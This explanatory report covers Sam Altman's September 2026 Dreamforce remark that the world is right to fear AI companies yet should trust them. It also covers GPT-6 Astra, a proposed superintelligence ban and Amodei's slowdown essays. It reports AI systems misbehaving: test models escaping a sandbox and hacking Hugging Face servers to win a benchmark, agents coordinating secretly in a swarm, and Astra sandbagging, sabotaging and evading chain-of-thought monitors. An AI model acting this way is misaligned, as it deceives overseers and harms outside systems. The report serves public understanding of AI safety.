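# Sam Altman's September 2026 remark that "the world is right to be afraid" of AI and should trust AI companies

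## Background: OpenAI, its rivals and the state of AI in September 2026

On Tuesday 15 September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "the world is right to be afraid" of AI companies gaining too much power (Constantin, *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*, 2026). He also said that the world "should trust that we are going to do the right thing" (The News International, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says world is 'right to be afraid'*, 2026). He was speaking on stage with Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, at Dreamforce, its annual conference in San Francisco.

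### The companies

OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, the assistant that runs on them. It began as a non-profit and grew into one of the most powerful technology firms after it launched ChatGPT in 2022, according to Manx Radio's coverage of a lawsuit over that change. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman accepted a working definition of AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically viable work, but added that people mean very different things by the term.

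Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its chief executive is Dario Amodei, and it was preparing to list its shares that September, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete for the same customers. OpenAI was still working with the other two on safety problems, according to 赵's *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

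These companies all train their models rather than writing out the models' behaviour as a set of rules. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns from vast quantities of data. Later, the company sets it tasks, grades its attempts and adjusts it towards the behaviour that earned good grades. The resulting model can behave in ways its developers did not expect, which is why so much of the argument about AI safety is about testing.

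### Five terms

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a *frontier model*, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines results from many tests into a single score, put Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of its Intelligence Index, with 53 points each. Claude Opus 5 had 51, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had 48 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had 47. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated on 9 September that Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable 5.1. With scores this close, a company that held back a single release could easily lose its place in the ranking.

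An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Astra can draft a tax return from a W-2, the form on which a US employer reports a worker's wages. According to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), it works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. An agent can mistakenly move money or delete a file itself, whereas a chatbot's mistake has such effects only if somebody acts on it.

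*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, an agent is misaligned if it gets round an access restriction to finish a task in a way its user would not have wanted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra, describes testing the model on a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from staff use of Codex, the company's coding agent. By OpenAI's own measure, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

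*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. At Dreamforce, Altman named "a loss of control accident" as one of two big dangers, along with too much concentration of power. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former Trump administration official, gave an extreme example in a memo he published at the start of September. He forecast agents whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would sit in no single place where a human could "pull the plug", as Axios quoted him.

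A *safety framework* is a company's published rules on which safeguards a model's capabilities require before the company continues training or releases the model. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Astra was the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by isolating its development systems more strictly, encrypting saved copies of the model and monitoring everything the model did. It also introduced an alignment test that could block a model from internal use.

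The finding also delayed the launch. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed Astra's release to add safety testing and gave a limited set of organisations access before ordinary paying customers. OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. The framework therefore changed what the company did, though OpenAI had written the thresholds itself and decided that Astra had crossed one.

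### What the models could do

OpenAI trained Astra at its Stargate site in Texas on more than 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation. It was the company's largest training run and the first in which other models played a significant part in supervising the training. In a demonstration video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI said the model could lay out a printed circuit board and had helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Axios noted the same day that it was still unclear whether Astra could do such work outside demonstrations without critical errors.

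Astra was in one respect harder to supervise than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it. Models of this kind write out intermediate reasoning, called the "chain of thought", before they answer or act, and developers or another model check it for signs of trouble. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

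The ability to underperform unnoticed matters especially for safety frameworks, because the safeguards they require depend on how capable a model looks in tests. However, most of these results come from exercises in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company found no evidence of encoded reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. OpenAI still called the decline serious.

OpenAI had a better model than Astra. On 2 September, the day before Astra's release, Altman told Axios that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which OpenAI published on 8 September, gave evidence for this. It presented a proof, produced by an unreleased internal system, that settled one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

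The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, a point at which the solution breaks down, in a finite time. The proof shows that a singularity can form, or, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts it, that the equations can sometimes "blow up". The question was one of seven that each carried a million-dollar prize, and only the second to be solved, as Scientific American pointed out.

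According to OpenAI's chronology, quoted by Willison, the company began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. It set the new model to work on all those still open and a few others. The agents reached the Navier–Stokes result on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started, and exchanged 2.7 million messages on that problem alone. Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), roughly 10,000 agents took part, the work cost millions of dollars, and OpenAI described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

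In the controversy mentioned in that headline, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method that he and his colleague Levent Alpöge had been using on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegations. The dispute is about credit and does not challenge the proof. Altman told Fortune that he had not expected such a result so soon.

Anyone with the right software can check a Lean proof, but the public had no access to the model that found this one and depended largely on OpenAI's account of what else the model could do.

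### The law

No US federal statute governed AI models when Altman spoke, so no federal law set out what developers had to test or when they had to stop. Altman had expected a "basic framework" for advanced AI to follow his testimony to Congress in 2023. After OpenAI models under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to a meeting, and OpenAI came under investigation in Alabama, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *OpenAI-chef* (2026). President Donald Trump called fears about AI's safety a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president.

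The most far-reaching proposal, a ban on artificial superintelligence, came from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on 3 September, the day of Astra's release, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called it "forthcoming legislation", though some news reports soon described the bill as already introduced. The two lawmakers did not unveil it until 23 September, eight days after Dreamforce, and it still had no bill number then, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

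The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit their plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. Companies that broke the rules would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Casar said the pause would not cover all AI systems.

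The scope of the proposed ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. OpenAI's charter defines AGI similarly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If Brockman was right about Astra, the ban as summarised might well have covered a product that OpenAI was already selling. News accounts of the text of 23 September describe a higher threshold, a system that *exceeds* human ability.

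Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. It was still unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules, as Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Lawmakers also had little time to consider it. They had returned from their summer break on 14 September, the day before Altman's appearance, and the House was due to leave again at the end of that week ahead of the midterm elections in early November. Neither party had an agreed position on how to regulate AI. The rules that most directly affected how OpenAI built and released its models were still ones it had written itself.

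### From the Hugging Face breach to Dreamforce

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | OpenAI models under test breach Hugging Face | B.T. |
| End of July | More than 1,000 tech employees call for a coordinated slowdown | The Straits Times |
| 18 August | News of OpenAI's two-week training pause | Fortune |
| 2 September | Altman tells Axios that far more capable models are coming | Axios |
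| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their bill | Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 8 September | The researcher Jacob Coxon announces that he is leaving Anthropic | The Straits Times |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes an essay urging slower AI development | 赵 |
| 14 September | Congress returns from its summer break | The News International |
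| 15 September | Altman speaks at Dreamforce | Constantin |

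## What Altman said at Dreamforce

Altman made the remark at the conference in an interview with Benioff, its host. Salesforce later published the conversation on YouTube. Earlier that day, during his opening keynote, Benioff had talked on stage with Amodei and with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said that AI needed no new laws.

The day was also a sales event. *AI progress and responsibility* (Albertson, 2026) linked the appearances of Amodei and Huang to products that Salesforce announced that day, one involving Anthropic's Claude and one built on an Nvidia model. Salesforce's listing for the main keynote names Nvidia, Anthropic and Siemens, but not OpenAI. *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* (Herrera, 2026) summarized Benioff's own position in the argument in its headline as "Regulate yourselves or get sued".

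### The conversation in order

Benioff asked why AI safety had been all over the news for the past few days. Altman answered that people had talked about the risks for some time, but the models had advanced further and faster than expected, Constantin reported for the technology site The Next Web. Altman said the model behind ChatGPT at its launch "could barely carry on a conversation", and that models were now writing complicated software and proving Millennium Prize problems.

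He also roughly compared AI models with mathematicians, according to 钛媒体's *Altman 对话 Benioff*, a column on a Chinese technology site. He put GPT-5.5 at about the level of an ordinary mathematics professor, GPT-5.6 among the top 1 or 2% of professors, and Astra a little higher. He said OpenAI's unreleased internal model could do things that the world's best mathematicians could not.

Altman then named two dangers, a loss-of-control accident and too much concentration of power, and turned to the Hugging Face breach, which he called the worst accident OpenAI had seen. He said OpenAI was running an older model on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, when the model broke out of its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) and hacked into one of Hugging Face's servers. His account simplified the incident, which according to 钛媒体 involved two models, the already public GPT-5.6 Sol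 and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

Altman treated the breach as an alignment problem. He said his team had never taught the model that it must not escape, hack or steal answers, no matter how strongly it was told to get the top score. According to the Danish news agency story in B.T., he said the breach had led to a reset at OpenAI and, he thought, across the industry. The same story includes, in this context, his remark that it now took far less imagination to picture how things could go wrong.

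钛媒体 says Altman opened with the Hugging Face story, while Constantin puts Benioff's question about recent days first. Constantin's order seems more likely, because 钛媒体's column is arranged by theme and begins with its most dramatic material.

Benioff offered aviation as a model for AI safety, and Altman replied that some accidents were unavoidable. 钛媒体 says Altman did not address the comparison directly. He must have done so at some point, because The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) reports that he pointed to the two US agencies that oversee and investigate flying.

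In the Chinese column's order, he next rejected the idea that technology is neutral and then discussed the power of AI companies. His comments on social media probably belong here too. 赵 reported that he considered short videos dangerous, though not inherently evil, and held parents, companies and governments jointly responsible. He said he liked watching them to relax but did not let his own children watch them.

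Altman said that the industry obviously should not stop open-source models, which anyone can download and run, but that open models able to do serious damage were not far off. He was sure that huge cyber threats were coming. 钛媒体 notes that he gave no date and did not define serious damage. He proposed having defensive agents monitor systems continuously instead of patching holes one at a time. He also brought up recursive self-improvement, in which models help develop their successors.

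Altman was optimistic about the products. He compared AI to fire taken from the gods and said a third wave was beginning after chatbots and coding agents, in which AI would do work for people without being asked. He said companies had "only scratched the surface" of this, in 赵's Chinese rendering, but he expected people's working habits to hold back adoption for years.

### What "this" refers to

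In Constantin's account, Altman said there was a real fear of some AI companies becoming too powerful and being able to "exert undue influence on the economy, push a worldview out on people". His next sentence was, "And I think the world is right to be afraid of this." In this account, "this" refers to the power of companies such as his own.

The other version comes from reports that follow the BBC. In *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*, Martin (2026) first quotes Altman as saying that "it doesn't take as much imagination as it used to" to see "how this could go wrong". The sentence about being afraid comes immediately after. Mészáros (2026), who credits the BBC in her story for the Hungarian site 444, joins the two remarks in one sentence. In this version, "this" can only mean AI going wrong.

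The fuller accounts support the first version. Constantin quotes what came immediately before the sentence, including the "And" that connects the two. Martin's quotation starts at "I think", and a "he said" separates it from the imagination line. Reporters often join remarks from different parts of a conversation this way, so Martin's version does not show that Altman said one right after the other. In 钛媒体's account, too, the passage on company power leads directly into the remark about fear.

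B.T.'s story is useful because it draws on both the BBC and the technology site TechRadar. It credits the fear of company power to TechRadar and the line about imagination to the BBC, and presents them separately, linking the second to Hugging Face. If Altman had just been speaking about social media, the worry about companies pushing "a worldview" would also follow naturally.

Altman may have said something similar twice. The BBC version does not badly misrepresent his views, since he named a loss-of-control accident as one of his two dangers. But the sentence reported around the world was about AI companies.

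### Seven other statements

1. There are two dangers, "a loss of control accident" or something else going seriously wrong, and too much concentration of power. The industry has to find "a sort of narrow path" between them. The difficulty, presumably, is that some ways of avoiding one danger make the other worse: if only a few companies may build the strongest models, there are fewer places where control can fail, but those companies hold more power.

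2. The world "should trust that we are going to do the right thing", Altman said, "because it's the right thing and we feel the magnitude of this". It is not clear whether "we" means OpenAI or all AI companies, though most reporters took it to mean the companies. In an earlier interview, excerpted by Fast Company Middle East, he gave a very different answer when the question was whether the world should trust him personally: "You shouldn't. No one person should be trusted here." His reason then was that OpenAI's board could fire him.

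3. "Some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology." This is milder than The News International's headline, which had him saying that accidents "are coming".

4. If safety falls behind, companies will slow down or stop. The reports differ on how firm this was. In Martin's, firms that could not keep "alignment and safety way ahead of capabilities" *would* "slow down or stop", which is close to a promise. In 赵's, they *should be prepared* to. In B.T.'s, the industry *will be able* to, if it reaches a point where it cannot keep up. Being able to stop is a much weaker commitment than undertaking to do so, and none of the three reports has him naming a measurement that would trigger it. In a Fortune interview published the same day, he also said that safety and not business pressure must decide how fast OpenAI moves.

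5. No company should make its safety depend on what its rivals do. Altman said that companies which promise to be responsible only if others are responsible too are part of the problem, because the public wants to hear that a company will act safely unconditionally. 钛媒体 prints this directly after the request for trust. If he said them in that order, "because it's the right thing" had a specific target: he was contrasting OpenAI with companies whose good behaviour comes with conditions.

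6. Altman is "very confident in our company's ability — our industry's ability — to do this safely". The quotation is from a Bloomberg story that ran as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026). Bloomberg took him to mean that companies could develop AI without significant harm to people at large, which leaves room for the smaller accidents he thought unavoidable. "Police" is the headline's word. Martin likewise reports that he thought AI companies capable of regulating themselves, but the words she quotes are only "We will get it right". Building AI safely and doing so without outside rules are separate claims, and his quoted words support only the first.

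7. He is disappointed with how the subject is covered. 赵 has the remark alongside the statement of confidence, without an example of the coverage he had in mind.

### How the remark travelled

TechRadar had published its story, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* (Moore, 2026), by 3.23 p.m. San Francisco time. The headline continued with "of AI influence", which could mean the influence of AI companies or of AI itself. B.T. published its story 74 minutes later, under a headline about fear of artificial intelligence. The Danish article's third paragraph still mentioned the companies' power, which did not match the headline.

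Two later versions appeared in Romania and Chile. The headline of Popa's *Altman, șeful OpenAI, a făcut lumii o promisiune, la San Francisco* (2026) was about a promise to the world, though the article's web address still contained the words about the world being right to fear. El Mostrador's *El jefe de OpenAI pide confiar en ellos* (2026) mentioned the fear but did not say what was feared.

| Outlet | Country or type | Headline, translated or shortened | Object of the fear |
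|---|---|---|---|
| TechRadar (Moore) | Technology site | "The world is right to be afraid" of AI influence | AI influence |
| B.T. | Denmark | The world has reason to fear artificial intelligence | AI |
| Wallstreetcn (赵) | China | AI industry can handle safety risks, media coverage is disappointing | No fear mentioned |
| HotNews (Popa) | Romania | Altman made the world a promise on behalf of AI firms | No fear mentioned |
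| The Next Web (Constantin) | Technology site | "The world is right to be afraid": Altman on AI power | AI power |
| 444 (Mészáros) | Hungary | People who fear AI are right, but we must still trust such companies | AI |
| Business Matters (Martin) | Britain | World should trust AI firms to keep technology safe | No fear mentioned |
| The News International | Pakistan | World is "right to be afraid" of AI, but must trust tech firms | AI |
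| El Mostrador | Chile | OpenAI's boss asks for trust, despite admitting "the world is right to be afraid" | Not stated |
| 钛媒体 | China | Will open-source models get out of control? | No fear mentioned |

Altman said it was right to fear that AI companies would gain too much power, then asked the world to trust those companies, which is hard to reconcile. The Hungarian and Pakistani headlines instead pair fear of AI with trust in the companies that make it, which is a coherent position. 钛媒体 kept the passage on power, and its columnist pointed out that OpenAI was among the most direct beneficiaries of the concentration Altman was warning about. The columnist suspected that Altman admitted the danger in order to have a say in the rules.

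### Whether this was his first public comment

According to Constantin, the BBC reported that Altman was speaking publicly for the first time since a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, went viral. Many other outlets repeated this, and Popa called the Dreamforce remarks Altman's first reaction. Coxon had announced his departure on 8 September.

Amodei published his essay calling for slower development on Saturday 12 September, three days before Dreamforce, and Altman backed it on X within hours, according to 钛媒体. In the same response, Altman committed OpenAI to bringing in independent evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. On 14 September, Wallstreetcn reported in a headline that he had called "again" for common safety standards and had described loss of control and monopoly as the worst outcomes of AI. He named the same two dangers to Benioff at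 Dreamforce the next day.

Some reports that repeated the BBC's statement also contained evidence against it. Martin writes that Altman had applauded Amodei's call, and Mészáros writes that Altman had liked the post about it. The BBC's statement is wrong if it refers to his first public comment of any kind, but the BBC may have meant the first time he had spoken aloud in public, which is compatible with the posts on X.

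## The resignation and the slowdown call of the week before

In the week before Dreamforce, the AI safety debate "broke into the public consciousness", Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. He attributed this mainly to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher. Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's CEO called for a slowdown, and Altman agreed.

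### Coxon's argument

Coxon had spent three years in pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to The Straits Times, he joined Anthropic in 2026 and considered it the more cautious of the two. On the evening of 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry altogether.

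Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience at 100 million people two days later. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the software blogger paddo, reported that the posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn. The audience was probably smaller than either figure, since one person can view a post several times.

Coxon expected that there would soon be superhuman AI systems that could hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources. He said the people building AI believe it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. He denied that this was marketing, saying that in his experience executives and senior researchers chose milder words for the press and admitted to more fear in private.

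Coxon explained why such people carry on differently for each company. He wrote that many at OpenAI have not really taken in what is at stake. He said people at Anthropic have, but they believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first.

A made-up example shows how this reasoning can trap everyone. Suppose Anthropic thinks it would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built superintelligence first, and that OpenAI would have a 20% chance. Continuing then looks like the safer choice for Anthropic, although a 10% chance of catastrophe is appalling. OpenAI can reason the same way with the numbers reversed. Both continue, and each can point to the other's progress as proof that stopping would have been useless. The chance might fall to 2% if everyone slowed down together, but no company can bring that about alone.

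Coxon objected that the companies had settled for the race too easily. He wrote that trying to solve alignment at top speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He also objected to who was making the choice, calling it a gamble that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack". The Straits Times reported that he considered Anthropic's efforts genuine but thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

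He was fairly hopeful about coordination within the United States, because the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more viable. He was less hopeful about the rest of the world, and he thought preventing a global race might take costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. His last post asked researchers at AI companies whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind.

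Outsiders cannot check what executives told Coxon in private. His first-hand knowledge of OpenAI also ended when he changed employers, probably before the July breach, so staff there may have begun to take the danger more seriously since he left. His claims about Anthropic have better support. In February the company had dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, giving much the same argument that Coxon described, and one of its senior researchers publicly agreed with him.

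### Hubinger's estimate

That researcher was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He replied on X within hours: "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to" do so.

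People soon restated Hubinger's remarks in stronger terms. Stanciuc summarized him as saying that Anthropic is not on a path to finding a plan, leaving out his "clearly". The summary at the top of paddo's post applies his odds to "this decade", which ends in about four years, instead of the next ten years. Hubinger also called the risk from current models "low", according to The Straits Times. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be a little over 1% a year, but his remark about current models suggests that he expects most of the danger to come later, from systems that do not exist yet.

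A figure like 10% is a degree of belief, not a measurement. An insurer can calculate the risk of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction to count. Nor can anyone check the estimate afterwards, because humanity's survival to 2036 would be compatible with a true chance of 1%, 10% or 50%. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how large the danger is, and a colleague's estimate of 3% would not show that it is wrong.

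It is much better evidence about what people at Anthropic believe. Coxon had said that those building AI privately fear it, and Hubinger, who heads the relevant research team, confirmed this for his own company under his own name. One person's number is still limited evidence, and Hubinger may well be more worried than the average employee, because people who fear AI are more likely to go into alignment research. His statement that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is arguably more useful, because he is in a good position to know whether such a plan exists.

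In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a fair objection to any single figure, though Amodei did not aim it at Hubinger. A person might put the risk at 15% if the race continues and 3% if it slows, and a reader who sees only "more than 10%" cannot tell which future it assumes. But the objection is no reason to think that the risk is small on the present course.

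Others doubted the motive. Trent (2026) argues in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic uses existential risk as marketing, and that Hubinger's estimate fits a pattern going back to the company's founding. But admitting that the company has no plan for controlling its future products would be an odd way to advertise them, particularly before a share listing, even if a warning that a product could end humanity does suggest that it is powerful.

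### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. According to paddo, he said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Berkowitz thought the essay was not necessarily a direct response to the resignation, and there is some support for this in Amodei having been among the tech employees who called for a coordinated slowdown at the end of July. He had still changed his mind since an earlier essay, in which he dismissed the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI as untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going.

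Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for the change. One is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, which Altman also brought up at Dreamforce. Amodei thinks recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

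The other reason is the Hugging Face breach. The evaluation group METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents risked their own test results on experiments that might help the group. Amodei called them a "fanatically devoted collective". He noted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and wanted every frontier company to act as if this breach had happened to it.

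Amodei extrapolated his best-known warning from the breach. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that is hard to remove, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The warning depends on capabilities continuing to grow at the recent rate and alignment staying about as bad as it was. He gave no calculation for the 6 to 12 months, and that period does not begin until mid-March 2027, so events have not yet tested the warning. News reports tended to use the near end of the range, as Berkowitz did with "as little as six months".

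The essay also addresses an old objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. Amodei agreed with this objection in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them for alignment problems was, he wrote, like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies spent it on alignment.

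### The three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any slowdown, because a company that promises to hold back can otherwise break the promise unseen. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.

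2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

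Only the first step was a commitment, as the consultant Vonk (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, and that step does not slow AI development by itself. Franzen noted that Anthropic was neither pausing development nor cutting back its own training runs. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm this. He says openly that it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

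Amodei and Coxon both think that the current speed is dangerous and that companies need to coordinate, but Coxon was prepared to stop improving capabilities for a time. Amodei still opposed that at the end of November. His follow-up essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

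The second step would account for most of the slowdown, but in his September outline of it, Amodei does not specify how fast is too fast. He went further in the follow-up, proposing principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five of them, including a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### The difficulty over China

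Amodei said any slowdown among democracies must be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slowed down by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the alignment risks themselves. If they avoided those risks, China would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He cited Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who had warned a few days earlier that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026).

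This ceiling is a problem for Amodei's plan because the American lead may be shorter than the extra year or two he hopes for. If the lead is two years, the democracies can take that time on their own. If it is six months, the rest depends on an agreement with China. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal.

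Amodei proposed lengthening the lead. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) reports that Amodei recommended refusing to sell China AI chips or the equipment for making them. Amodei also wanted stronger security at AI companies and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of somebody else's. Security matters because a rival that steals a finished model wipes out the lead at once. Shultz replied that distillation, as Amodei describes it, is a commercial concern and not a threat to national security.

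However, lengthening the lead could make the third step harder. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argued that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cited a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if they believed American companies were close to AGI.

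Bauschard also thought that Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A country can lead in models, robotics, manufacturing or energy, and a better model does not by itself produce drones, which need factories, minerals and trained engineers. This is a good objection to the military half of Amodei's argument. Bauschard's other complaint, that Amodei fears losing control of AI in general but assumes China's AI will obey China, is weaker because the passage he quotes covers both cases. Amodei says there that the Chinese projects would face the alignment risks, and that military domination would follow if they got through them.

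Shultz attacked the comparison between the US and China. Amodei had written that US companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks. Shultz called this patently untrue, because if it were true, researchers like Coxon would not be speaking out. Amodei also wrote in his essay that incidents like the Hugging Face one have happened across the industry, which supports Shultz's point. Shultz also saw no evidence for the suggestion that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. In an interview with CBS News, Amodei would say only that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons.

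### Who agreed, and to what

Altman replied on X the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. There is some support for that, since Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already called for "extreme caution" and wanted governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority. Altman's one specific promise was to match Anthropic on evaluators. He did not say which work OpenAI would slow down, or by how much.

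Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops AI models, wrote "Dario is right", which did not commit him to any action. Berkowitz pointed out that Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data-centre capacity as well as a competitor. Trent counted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who agreed within hours. Shultz said more cautiously that the essay seemed to have started a dialogue among Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, which he welcomed because the four have so much power.

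Amodei said in an interview that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. A few days later, Altman asked the world to trust AI companies.

### Whether the essay served Anthropic

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya responded within the day. He interpreted Amodei as arguing to "stop open source" and to concentrate enormous technological and economic power in Anthropic. Amodei's summary of the three steps does not mention open-source models. However, limits on the rate of progress could still affect developers who release their models openly, and a crackdown on distillation would hurt those who train models on the leading companies' outputs.

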